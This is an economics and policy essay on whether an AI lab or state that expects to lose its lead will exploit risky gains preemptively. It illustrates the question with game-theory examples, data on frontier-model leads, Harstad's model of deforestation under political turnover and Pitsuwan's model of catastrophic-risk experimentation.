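# Preemption and restraint when the lead in AI is temporary

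## The choice facing a leader who expects to be overtaken

A company or state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may soon lose its lead. Until then, it can sell a system that no rival can match, use that system to train a stronger one, or put pressure on a rival. Some of these actions carry risks for other people. A cautious leader can forgo them, but if the next leader is less cautious, the first will have given up a gain without preventing anything. Economists have studied this problem in natural resource management, where Bård Harstad modelled governments that cut a forest early because they expect their successors to cut it. Scholars of war have studied it in states that fear their own decline.

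Suppose a laboratory has just trained the strongest model in existence and expects a rival to have something comparable within months. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair systems and people who break into them. The laboratory can sell access, scale the model up further, or keep it from the public while the owners of important software fix the flaws it finds. A similar situation arose in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), GPT-5.5 appeared to be about as capable as Mythos of carrying out a cyberattack, if slightly worse. OpenAI relied on safeguards that make GPT-5.5 refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

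A transient leader is a laboratory that is ahead now but expects that a rival may overtake it. Its successor is whoever leads next. Restraint means forgoing a gain that the lead makes available, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Exploitation means taking the gain when some of the harm falls on others or on the future, whether or not the gain outweighs the harm. Exploitation is preemptive if the leader takes the gain only because it expects a successor to take it later. Preemptive exploitation looks the same from outside as the ordinary kind, because the difference is what the leader would have done if it had trusted its successor. The release of GPT-5.5, for example, could have been either kind.

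In a preventive attack, one side uses force or sabotage against a rival now to stop it from becoming stronger later. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes what a state might do if it feared a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. The options escalate from cyberattacks on training runs to covert damage to data centres, conventional missile strikes, and finally nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent.

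### To whom the lead passes

The lead may pass to a rival company, a rival state, or a new government or management at home. The leader's problem differs somewhat in each case.

A rival company builds its own models, so the leader's restraint gives it only time. The company that falls behind usually stays in business and may regain the lead a few months later. Companies that operate in the same country also share courts and regulators that could in principle enforce an agreement between them.

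Rival states have no such authority above them, and they could lose their security. They most fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Delaney describes how a small lead might grow into one. A state whose AI systems take over AI research could improve those systems faster and faster, and turn the widening gap into economic and then military superiority. As a reason for doubt, he says that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon an adversary has.

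A change of control at home differs from both, because the successor takes over the same assets. A new management inherits the trained models, chips and staff, and a new government inherits the old one's powers and contracts. The successor can still take any gain the predecessor passed up. People often know the date of the change in advance, as with the end of a US president's term. Ownership can shift more gradually. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that day in *AI #195*, and investors who buy its shares may not agree with the founders about when to hold a model back.

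### Reasoning backward from the successor's move

In a simple example, laboratory A leads this year and laboratory B will lead next year. Each can release a dangerous model while it leads. Only the first release matters. The laboratory that makes it gains 4 units, and the damage occurs only once because attackers have the tool from then on. A counts that damage as a loss of 6 units, while B counts it as a loss of 3 because it cares less about the damage or expects to suffer less from it.

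The way to solve such a problem is to start at the end. Suppose A has held back and next year has come. B can release and get 4 − 3 = 1, or hold back and get nothing, so B releases. Now return to this year. A can foresee B's release, and has to compare a loss now with a loss later. For that it needs a discount factor, written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9 the three possible courses of events have these values, seen from this year:

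| Course of events | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A releases this year | 4 − 6 = −2 | −3 |
| A holds back, B releases next year | 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4 | 0.9 × (4 − 3) = 0.9 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |

A releases, since −2 is better than −5.4, but it would have held back if it could have counted on B to do the same. This is the simplest form of preemptive exploitation. If A could reliably sabotage B's project while losing less than 2, its best move would be that preventive attack.

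In this example, patience favours preemption. A would hold back only if δ were below one third, because a very impatient A gives little weight to damage that comes next year. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, finds that patience favours slowing down in a model where two firms choose how fast to develop AI and the danger grows the further they race ahead of safety work. The effect of patience depends on what happens later if the leader waits.

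A's choice also depends on how likely it thinks it is to keep the lead. Let p, the retention probability, be the chance that A is still ahead next year. If A is still ahead, it will hold back again, so the expected loss from restraint this year falls to (1 − p) × 5.4, which is less than 2 when p is above roughly 0.63. A laboratory that thinks it has a two-in-three chance of staying ahead should therefore wait, but one with the same values and the same rival that puts its chance at one in two should not.

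Both laboratories would be better off if both held back, since A would get 0 instead of −2 and B would get 0 instead of −3. B might gladly promise restraint this year. But when its turn comes, releasing will be worth 1 to B and keeping the promise will be worth 0, and A knows that. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot bind its future self to keep it. Heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer such a pause but found it very hard to make an agreement enforceable. The problem is worse between states. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the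 United States could do before gaining a decisive strategic advantage that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work on it, though he mentions the possibility of building the limits into the AI systems themselves.

In the example, each laboratory's plan depends only on the current situation, meaning who leads and whether anyone has released the model yet. Such plans form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each is the best reply to the others in every situation that could arise. B's plan must therefore be its best one even for the case in which A has held back, although A never does. Past conduct matters only through its effect on the current situation, so B does not reward A for having waited, and nobody punishes a broken promise. This assumption does not make a two-year example less realistic, because there is no later year in which anyone could punish B. It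 is a real restriction in a longer rivalry, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also examines strategies that depend on past conduct, including a threat to race forever after any breach.

Backward reasoning can also end in restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The argument assumes that each firm can immediately see what the other is doing and trusts the other to be rational.

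### How long leads last at the end of 2026

Among companies, rivals catch up with the leader quickly. A common measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and ProPakistani (2026) noted that Anthropic had not led the index since the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put at 174 points to 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic led alone for about eight days, because by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

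The size of such a lead is less certain than its brevity. Two Epoch AI publications differ by three points on GPT-6 Astra, which Lee had earlier scored at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The whole gap between that model and Fable 5.2 was five points. Who leads also depends on the task. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Gemini 4 Carbon kept first place in a test of business workflows, with 53.9% to 51.4%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on another benchmark but judged it bad at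 software engineering. Each of the three companies could therefore have called itself the leader that month, and had reason to see the other two as successors.

Revenue from a lead also fades quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that Vercel, which routes developers' requests to AI models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. Vercel's customers can switch models easily, so the figure probably overstates how fast other buyers leave. But a few months of restraint could cost a laboratory most of what a model would have earned from customers like Vercel's.

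The gap between the United States and China is longer. Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model, so the distance to the frontier is probably greater. In September Mozilla had estimated a lag of three to six months for models whose trained parameters anyone can download (open-weight models), as is the case for many Chinese models. Tom's Hardware says the gap might widen to nine months, partly because Washington has tightened the rules for renting chips to Chinese firms and American laboratories have made it harder to train other models on their models' output. Interested parties tend to give lower figures. In April DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, while the US National Institute of Standards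 and Technology found a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro, in an assessment that Inc. Russia (2026) summarises.

A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, by contrast, found the best Chinese models only 3% behind in early October, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The comparison uses scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a test with a fixed maximum score. Scores on such tests bunch together as models improve, so a small difference can represent a lag of many months. The comparison also predates Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, when the best Chinese model scored 47. The estimates in months are a better guide to how far behind the Chinese models are in time.

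A seven-month lag means that China needs roughly seven months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has normally moved on. If the lag stays constant, China never leads. So p looks much higher for the United States as a country than for any one American company. For some dangers, though, the lag matters more than who leads, because a follower's model can also do harm. Releasing a model that can break into a hospital's network is harmful whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. Where only the strongest benefits, as with a decisive strategic advantage, the leader has to ask whether anyone will overtake it. Delaney makes the related point that China has less reason to launch a preventive attack if it is confident that it can follow closely.

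### Leads that outsiders cannot measure

Almost all of these figures describe released models, and the laboratories have stronger ones. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model that proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal models, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

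Outside testers cannot close this gap by themselves. They could not evaluate Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's safeguards also passed roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index from its public sibling, Fable 5, to an older model, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the older model's answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Companies can therefore tie on a public index while one of them has a long lead internally, and a rival that knows this has to guess. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version with such a delay between building a model and deploying it. The longer the delay, the further a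 firm can run ahead before its rival can respond, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a slow pace.

Military use is even harder to observe. Benchmark scores do not show which armed forces are using a model, on what targets, or with how many chips. Nor do high scores guarantee that a model is useful for ordinary work. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

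Governments and companies still have to act on some estimate of their lead. Amodei has called for pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work, and he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of Chinese strengths in talent, electricity and data drives the policy more than any measurement does, and that most of these strengths matter little to the frontier. If she is right, a higher measured p may affect A's decision less than the example suggests, because A acts on what it believes p to be.

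## How expected exploitation later causes exploitation now

In the example of the two laboratories, B's decision was easy because nobody came after it. Most leaders have successors. If B also expected to lose the lead, it would have to guess what C would do, and A would have to guess what B would guess. *The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2023) models an endless chain of successors, in which the leaders are political parties that take turns in government and can exploit a tropical forest.

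### A forest that passes from party to party

Each period is one term of office. The party in power decides what share x of the remaining forest to clear, and whoever governs next inherits the rest and faces the same decision. Cleared land becomes farmland permanently, although Harstad also considers forests that partly grow back. In the basic model all parties have the same aims, so a party expects its successors to be as greedy and as patient as it is.

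A unit of cleared forest is worth A₁ to the party in power and A₀ to one out of power. The difference, Δ = A₁ − A₀, is the private premium. Harstad expects a premium mainly because a governing party can spend some of the revenue on its own perks, while the opposition benefits only from spending on public goods. A unit left standing gives every party a benefit of b per term. Clearing a share x of a forest of size S costs (c/2)x²S, so doubling the share quadruples the cost, as happens when a party clears the cheapest plots first. The retention probability p is the same for every later term.

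Harstad illustrates the model with numbers for Brazil. A term lasts four years, and A₀ serves as the unit of measurement:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | Gain from a cleared unit, out of power | 1 |
| A₁ | Gain from a cleared unit, in power | 1.333 |
| Δ | Private premium | 0.333 |
| b | Benefit per term from a standing unit | 0.198 |
| B | Value of a unit that stands forever, b/(1 − δ) | 1.32 |
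| c | Steepness of the clearing cost | 2.12 |
| δ | Discount factor per term | 0.85 |
| p | Retention probability | 1/7 |

With these numbers, a party out of power values a unit of forest at 1.32 if it stands and at 1 if a rival clears it, so it much prefers that the forest stand. Once in power, the same party gains very slightly more from clearing the unit (1.333) than from preserving it forever (1.32), before subtracting the cost of clearing.

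### How much to clear

Consider the last unit that the party thinks of clearing. Clearing it brings A₁ and costs cx, because by then only the more expensive plots are left. Leaving it brings b this term and passes the unit on to the next term. Call its value at that point, to today's party, v. Seen from today it is worth δv. The party goes on clearing until the two sides balance, which happens when A₁ − cx = b + δv. Its best reply is therefore

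xₜ = (A₁ − b − δv(xₛ)) / c

where xₜ is the share it clears today and xₛ is the share it expects every later party to clear.

To find v, take one later term. Successors clear xₛ of what is left. Today's party will be the one doing the clearing with probability p, so it values each of those units at Aₚ = pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀. On the rest it gets b. It also bears the cost of clearing, which in the model falls on all parties alike. The forest then shrinks by the share cleared, the next term counts for δ times as much, and the same thing happens again. Adding up all later terms gives

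v(xₛ) = [xₛAₚ + (1 − xₛ)b − (c/2)xₛ²] / [1 − δ(1 − xₛ)]

The share of the forest that each party clears doesn't depend on the forest's size, because every gain and cost is proportional to that size. Harstad proves that the game has exactly one Markov perfect equilibrium, in which every party clears the same share, so xₜ = xₛ.

Successors affect today's choice only through v. With the Brazilian numbers, Aₚ is about 1.05, so a successor that clears a unit replaces something worth 1.32 to today's party with something worth 1.05, minus the cost of clearing. The more units today's party expects successors to clear, the less it gains by leaving any of them standing.

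### From one expectation to the next

Suppose that today's party expects its successors to clear nothing. A unit it leaves standing is then worth v = 1.32, and its best reply is to clear (1.333 − 0.198 − 0.85 × 1.32) / 2.12, or about 0.6% of the forest. But its successors will be in the same position and would also clear 0.6%. That lowers v to 1.309 and raises today's best reply to 1.1%. If successors clear 1.1%, the best reply is 1.4%, and further rounds give 1.6% and 1.8%. Each increase is about 0.7 times the one before, so the process settles at about 2.1%, where the party clears exactly as much as it expects its successors to clear. (Harstad gives 2%. The difference comes from rounding in b and c.)

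Harstad describes this as a domino process, and the dominoes fall backward in time. The rounds take place in the party's reasoning, so a party that thinks the chain through clears 2.1% in its first term, before any successor has done anything. The end point also has a formula:

x = k + √(k² + 2(1 − δ)(A₁ − B)/(δc)), where k = (1 − p)Δ/c − (1 − δ)/δ

For Brazil, k is −0.042 and the square root is 0.063, which again gives 0.021.

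A party that could trust every successor to leave the forest alone would clear 0.6%. The remaining 1.5 percentage points, more than two thirds of the total, are preemptive clearing.

Even the party in power is worse off as a result. Each unit of forest is worth about 1.29 to it in equilibrium, but would be worth 1.32 under a rule that stopped every party from clearing any. The laboratories faced the same commitment problem because B cared less than A about the damage. Harstad's parties all care equally, but each still clears more forest because it expects the others to clear it later.

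### The multiplier

The factor of 0.7 between one round and the next is the slope of the best reply, meaning how much more today's party clears for each extra point it expects of its successors. In equilibrium Harstad finds that it equals

slope = δ(1 − p)Δ / (c[1 − δ(1 − x)])

Successors keep clearing until one more unit would bring them, as the party in power, no further gain. Today's party would want them to stop at the same point if it were sure to be in power then. But with probability 1 − p it will be out of power and get Δ less, so it loses (1 − p)Δ on average, or 0.29, for each extra unit they clear. If the rate of clearing rises permanently, that loss recurs every term on whatever forest remains. Dividing by 1 − δ(1 − x), about 0.17, adds up those losses, and multiplying by δ discounts the total to the present. Finally, c determines how much the party reacts, since it clears little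 extra land if the cost rises steeply. The result is 0.69.

The multiplier is µ = slope/(1 − slope), or about 2.2. Suppose a higher soy price would lead each party to clear an additional 0.1 points if it expected its successors to behave as before. Each party knows that its successors face the same price, so it adds 0.069 points, then another 0.047 because they will reason in the same way, and so on, for a total of 0.32 points. The direct effect is 0.1, and changed expectations add the other 0.22. Kane (2023), in *How to Convince a Country Not to Chop Down Its Rainforest*, explains the multiplier more loosely, writing that if farming interests are expected to raise future deforestation by some amount, current deforestation rises by twice as much. In the equations it rises by only 0.69 times as much. The factor of about two is the total effect of changed expectations divided by the direct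 effect.

Expected conservation later can likewise cause conservation now. Suppose the value of standing forest rises by 1%, from b = 0.198 to 0.200. If successors went on clearing 2.1%, today's party would cut its clearing to about 1.6%. But successors also value the forest more, and once today's party takes that into account, clearing stops altogether. Small payments for conservation could therefore have large effects, which is one of Harstad's main reasons for studying the problem.

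The multiplier depends heavily on how secure the party in power is:

| Retention probability p | Share cleared per term | Slope | µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 1/7 | 2% | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 1/2 | 1% | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |

An even chance of being in power later cuts the multiplier by two thirds. At p = 1 the domino effect disappears, because today's party is its own successor and later clearing is what it would choose anyway. A small change from that best choice makes almost no difference to v. Some clearing still happens, because the party in power gains a little from it.

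The domino effect also disappears at Δ = 0, where a party does not mind who does the clearing. How much clearing remains depends on how the premium is eliminated. If better controls stop the party in power from taking perks, A₁ falls to 1 and nobody wants to clear anything. If the opposition gets an equal share of the perks, A₀ rises to 1.333 and clearing continues at 0.6%. Van der Ploeg (2018), in *Political economy of dynamic resource wars*, finds a related condition in a model of rival factions, where the threat of removal makes factions extract more voraciously if they do not share the proceeds equally.

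Greater patience (a higher δ) has two opposite effects. It makes standing forest more valuable, since the forest's benefits lie mostly in the future. It also makes the slope steeper, because a party that cares more about later terms has more to lose from what its successors do in them.

### What the Brazilian numbers rest on

Harstad calls the calibration a very first attempt and says a serious one is beyond the paper's scope. He calculates the discount factor from a rate of 4% a year over a four-year term. For the private premium, he starts from an estimate by Andersen and colleagues (2017) that about 15% of windfall oil income in autocracies ends up in secret accounts in tax havens. He doubles that figure because parties also spend money on perks, and that money never reaches a secret account. Brazil is a democracy and the resource here is forest, so the estimate is at best a rough guide.

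Harstad chooses the other three values to fit the rate of deforestation. According to World Bank data, Brazil lost between 1% and 3% of its forest in each four-year period over two decades. Harstad assumes that 3% corresponds to a party with no chance of being in power later and 1% to a party with an even chance. These assumptions fix b and c, and the average loss of about 2% then implies p = 1/7, which he says does not look unrealistic. He uses no direct measure of how long Brazilian governments last.

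The estimate of secret accounts does not affect the multiplier µ. If Δ were half as large, c would have to be halved too to fit the same deforestation rates, and the slope depends only on the ratio between them. The value of 2.2 therefore comes from the discount factor and the assumed link between deforestation and political survival. If deforestation rates of 1% to 3% corresponded to retention probabilities from 0.9 to 0, instead of from 0.5 to 0, µ would be only about 1.1.

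The predicted rate of clearing is even more fragile, since it depends on the small gap between 1.333 and 1.32. Raising b by 1% ends deforestation, and lowering b by 1% increases the rate from 2.1% to 3.7%. The calibration illustrates well how large the domino effect could be, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in Brazil.

### Elections, ministers and forests

The model predicts that parties that expect to lose power will clear forest faster. This prediction is easier to check, for example by looking at close elections. *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods* (Sanford 2023) found that competitive elections were associated with more deforestation over three decades. An earlier version (Sanford 2018) combined maps of primary forest from 1975 to 2005 with the results of 523 national elections. It compared each patch of land, about 55 km across, with that patch's own average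 and controlled for economic and population growth. The average patch lost 0.24 percentage points of forest cover a year. In years when the winner's margin was under 10 points, the loss was about 0.06 points greater than in years without an election, or roughly a quarter more. Across all elections, the difference was only 0.02 points.

*The role of elections as drivers of tropical deforestation* (Morpurgo et al., 2023) found a similar pattern in 55 tropical countries between 2001 and 2018. Deforestation was higher in years with a competitive election to the lower chamber than in years with an uncompetitive one.

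These results fit the prediction about p, but Sanford explains them differently from Harstad. In Harstad's model, the party takes its chance of survival as given. Sanford's politicians clear forest to raise p, because they can hand out the land to win votes. The paper opens with a remark by a Kenyan official in 1998: "If an election were held every year, there would be no forest left." The pattern of clearing in Kenya's Mau forest reserve, which lies in three counties, also points toward vote-buying. Most of the part in Nakuru, where both sides could win, has become farmland. Most of the forest still stands in Narok, which reliably voted for the opposition, and in Bomet, which reliably voted for the government. A government that worried only about what its successor would do with the forest would have had just as much reason to clear it in those two counties.

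Close elections may also lead people to clear forest early for fear that the next government will pass new laws against deforestation, a possibility Morpurgo's team raises in Mongabay's *Do elections spur deforestation* (2023). Expected restraint would cause this rush, the reverse of Harstad's mechanism, but the two would look much the same in satellite images.

The size of the political effect is also in some doubt. According to Böhmelt and Bernauer (2025), in *New evidence reveals curvilinear relationship between levels of democracy and deforestation*, Sanford's published article reports that countries in transition to democracy lost an additional 0.8% of their forest each year. They object that counting patches of land makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the patches in a country share one political system. When they compared whole countries using Sanford's data, democracy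 had no statistically significant effect, which matches Sanford's own weaker results at that level. They found that deforestation was fastest in partial democracies, slower in full autocracies and slowest in full democracies. Their objection applies mainly to the finding about transitions, but Sanford's finding about close elections also relies on patches.

Ministers in a transitional government in the Democratic Republic of Congo were closer to Harstad's parties. *The political economy of Natural resources* (Collier, 2010) reports that they knew they had about three years in office. The government signed many contracts that gave mining and other extractive companies very generous terms in return for signature bonuses. It received the bonuses at once, while the lost royalties would have gone to later governments. By 2006 the treasury was receiving $86,000 a year in royalties, although the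 country exported several hundred million dollars' worth of commodities. The ministers had a large private premium and almost no prospect of staying in office. This is a single case, though, and ministers with secure jobs might have signed similar contracts.

Harstad also cites Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro, when deforestation was high and his low approval ratings suggested he would not be in power for long. But Brazil's farm lobby had endorsed Bolsonaro, so he would have had reason to permit clearing even with a safe majority.

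None of this evidence isolates the domino effect, and Harstad himself calls the evidence scarce. A low p can speed up clearing even if a party's expectations of its successors stay the same, because a party that loses office also loses its own chance to clear the land later. A direct test of the domino effect would compare governments that are equally likely to survive but expect different behavior from their successors.

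Collier describes a prudent government that has a windfall from high commodity prices and fears that its successor will be ill-motivated. If it saves the money, it hands spending power to a government that will waste it. The prudent government may therefore be right to spend the windfall now, although steady saving would be better for the country. All later governments are worse off as a result, including the wasteful one, which would gain if it could promise in advance to use the savings well.

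### Why oil is different

Insecure ownership does not always speed up exploitation. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, found that countries with less secure ownership extracted their oil more slowly. They measured the security of ownership in each country with an index of the political conditions that go together with high investment in general. An increase of one standard deviation in security, a typical difference between countries, went together with 46% more drilling and 25% more oil production relative to reserves. Forests fared worse under insecurity, as Harstad would expect. In a country less secure by the same amount, the change in forest stock over five years was 2.3 percentage points worse, about half the average change.

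Bohn and Deacon explain the difference by the capital each activity needs. People can clear a forest with ordinary labour and sell the timber at once. An oil company has to pay for exploration, wells and pipelines before it earns anything, and it will hold back if a government may seize them. Collier gives an example from Guinea in which a commitment problem prevented exploitation. Alcoa mined bauxite there for many years. Processing the ore into aluminium on the spot would have been much cheaper than shipping it out raw, but it required an investment of around $1 billion. The government could not bind itself to leave the profits alone once the plant was there, so Alcoa did not build it.

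Once the equipment is in place, an owner who may lose the field has a reason to pump faster. Bohn and Deacon looked for this in changes over time within each of 25 countries. As ownership became less secure, production sped up in Iran, Iraq and Oman and slowed down in four other countries, but most countries showed no clear effect. In *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012) also judge the evidence on ownership risk mixed and offer a model that could explain it.

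The forest result comes from only 71 countries over a single five-year period, and it shrank by half and lost statistical significance when Bohn and Deacon used a method less sensitive to extreme cases. Their index also measures an investor's risk of losing an asset, which is related to, but not the same as, a party's risk of losing office. Even so, the contrast with oil draws attention to an assumption in Harstad's model, that a party pays for the clearing and collects the gain in the same term. If a leader has to invest for years before a lead brings any gain, the fear of being overtaken may discourage the investment instead of hastening exploitation.

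### Debt left to successors

Economists had already studied how governments shift costs onto their successors by borrowing. Harstad cites Persson and Svensson's *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989) and Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (1990) among the works that established that political turnover leads to the accumulation of debt. A government that borrows can spend the money while in power and leave at least part of the repayment to its successors. Governments with natural resources can do this by borrowing abroad with the resources as collateral, as Collier points out.

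In his lecture slides on the model, Harstad contrasts debt, which a later government can pay off, with the clearing of an ancient forest, which it cannot reverse during its term. He argues that the multiplier requires exploitation to be irreversible.

He also distinguishes his model from one by Alesina and Drazen (1991), in which policymakers put off stabilising an economy. Stabilisation is also a step that a country takes once and for all, but each policymaker would be glad if another took it, so the danger is that everyone waits too long. In Harstad's forest, each party hopes that nobody else will take the irreversible step, and hurries because it fears that somebody will.

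## When each user of a dangerous technology is followed by another

Each party in Harstad's model leaves its successor a smaller forest. A dangerous technology, however, is not used up, so the next user has as much to gain from it as the last. *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models an endless chain of users who decide in turn whether to take a risk that also falls on the previous user.

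Each user lives for two periods. In the first, it decides whether to use a new technology. In the second, its successor faces the same decision, and the earlier user can gain nothing more but still suffers from any catastrophe. Pitsuwan writes about human generations and gives AI and biotechnology as examples of technologies that firms develop for private profit. A temporary leader in AI is in a similar position. Once a rival overtakes it, the rival earns the profits, but a disaster caused by the rival's model can still hurt the old leader.

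The technology is either harmless or dangerous, and nobody knows which. Using it brings a private benefit s. If it is dangerous, each use also has a probability λ of causing a catastrophe. Everyone alive during a catastrophe loses 1 unit, and the catastrophe is over by the next period. The belief in danger, q, is the probability that users assign to the technology being dangerous. A user therefore expects a gain of s and a loss of qλ from its own use, and a further loss, weighted by the discount factor δ, from any use by its successor.

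Each use is also a test of whether the technology is dangerous. A catastrophe proves that it is, and then nobody uses it again, because λ is greater than s by assumption. If nothing goes wrong, the probability q that the technology is dangerous falls to q(1 − λ)/(1 − qλ). With λ = 0.5, one safe use lowers q from 0.50 to 0.33.

A short-sighted user, who ignores the successor, uses the technology if q is below s/λ. With s = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.40.

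### How the next user changes the choice

Suppose that q is 0.50 and δ is 0.9. Using the technology brings a benefit of 0.2 and expected damage of 0.25, so a short-sighted user would hold back. But suppose the successor will use it unless a catastrophe happens first. If today's user holds back, it faces a 0.25 chance of a catastrophe in the next period, which is worth −0.225 after discounting. If it goes ahead, there is a 0.25 chance of a catastrophe at once, which would stop the successor, so the chance of a catastrophe in the next period falls to 0.125. The total is 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.125, or about −0.163. This is better than −0.225, so today's user goes ahead.

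Pitsuwan says, roughly, that if the next generation is going to sabotage the world, this one would rather do it now and get some of the benefits. The motive in the equations is narrower. Today's user can have the benefit of 0.2 whatever its successor does. The successor's plan matters because an early catastrophe would prevent a later one, so today's risk adds less expected harm.

Now suppose q is 0.35. A short-sighted user would go ahead, for an expected gain of 0.025. But the successor may be more careful, and refuse to use the technology unless someone has first used it safely. A safe use today would lower q to 0.21 and encourage the successor to go ahead, which might harm today's user. That possibility lowers the expected gain by 0.079, to −0.054. Holding back is worth 0, because the successor will hold back too.

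| Belief in danger (q) | What the successor will do | Value of using | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Use it unless there is a catastrophe today | −0.163 | −0.225 |
| 0.50 | Use it only after a safe use today | −0.163 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Use it unless there is a catastrophe today | −0.054 | −0.158 |
| 0.35 | Use it only after a safe use today | −0.054 | 0 |

At both beliefs, the right choice depends entirely on the successor's plan.

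Pitsuwan looks for Markov perfect equilibria in which all users follow the same plan, and proves that in every such equilibrium they use the technology if q is at or below a threshold and otherwise leave it alone. There is a range of possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium | the larger of s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))) and (s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 − s) | 0.28 |
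| Short-sighted | s/λ | 0.40 |
| Best for society | (s/λ)(δλ + 1 − δ)/(δs + 2(1 − δ)) | 0.58 |
| Highest equilibrium | s/(λ(1 − δλ)) | 0.73 |

The highest threshold is the belief at which s − qλ + δqλ² equals zero. The last term is the later damage that an early catastrophe would prevent. For the lowest threshold, 0.28, the user instead subtracts δqλ(1 − λ), the expected damage from a successor encouraged by a safe use.

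The other formula for the lowest threshold gives 0.25, the value q falls to after one safe use starting from 0.40. If everyone's threshold were below 0.25, a user with a belief just under 0.40 would use the technology once, because doing so would not encourage its successor, and the plan would fail.

Pitsuwan calls equilibria with thresholds above s/λ preemptive and the others cautious.

### Why the model does not predict an outcome

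Take q = 0.50 again, and suppose everyone's threshold is 0.60. Each user uses the technology because it expects its successor to use it. If everyone's threshold is 0.45, each user knows that if it holds back, its successor will too, so nobody ever uses the technology. The users have the same values and information in both cases. They differ only in what they expect of one another, and their expectations are correct in both cases.

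In the first case, use continues until something goes wrong, and if the technology is dangerous, a catastrophe happens after two uses on average. In the second case there is no catastrophe, but if the technology is harmless, nobody learns that it is.

Harstad's parties also reason about their successors, but their reasoning leads to a single rate of clearing. In Pitsuwan's model, a known end date also leads to a single outcome. The last user has no successor and uses the technology only if q is at most 0.40. If q is 0.50, the second-to-last user can safely hold back, because it knows the last user will too. If q is 0.35, the last user will go ahead anyway, so caution would achieve nothing. The second-to-last user therefore also has a threshold of 0.40, and so does everyone before it. Pitsuwan compares this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last if the game has no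 fixed end but breaks down if the players know which round is the last. In Pitsuwan's model, though, a fixed end rules out the most reckless equilibria as well as the most cautious.

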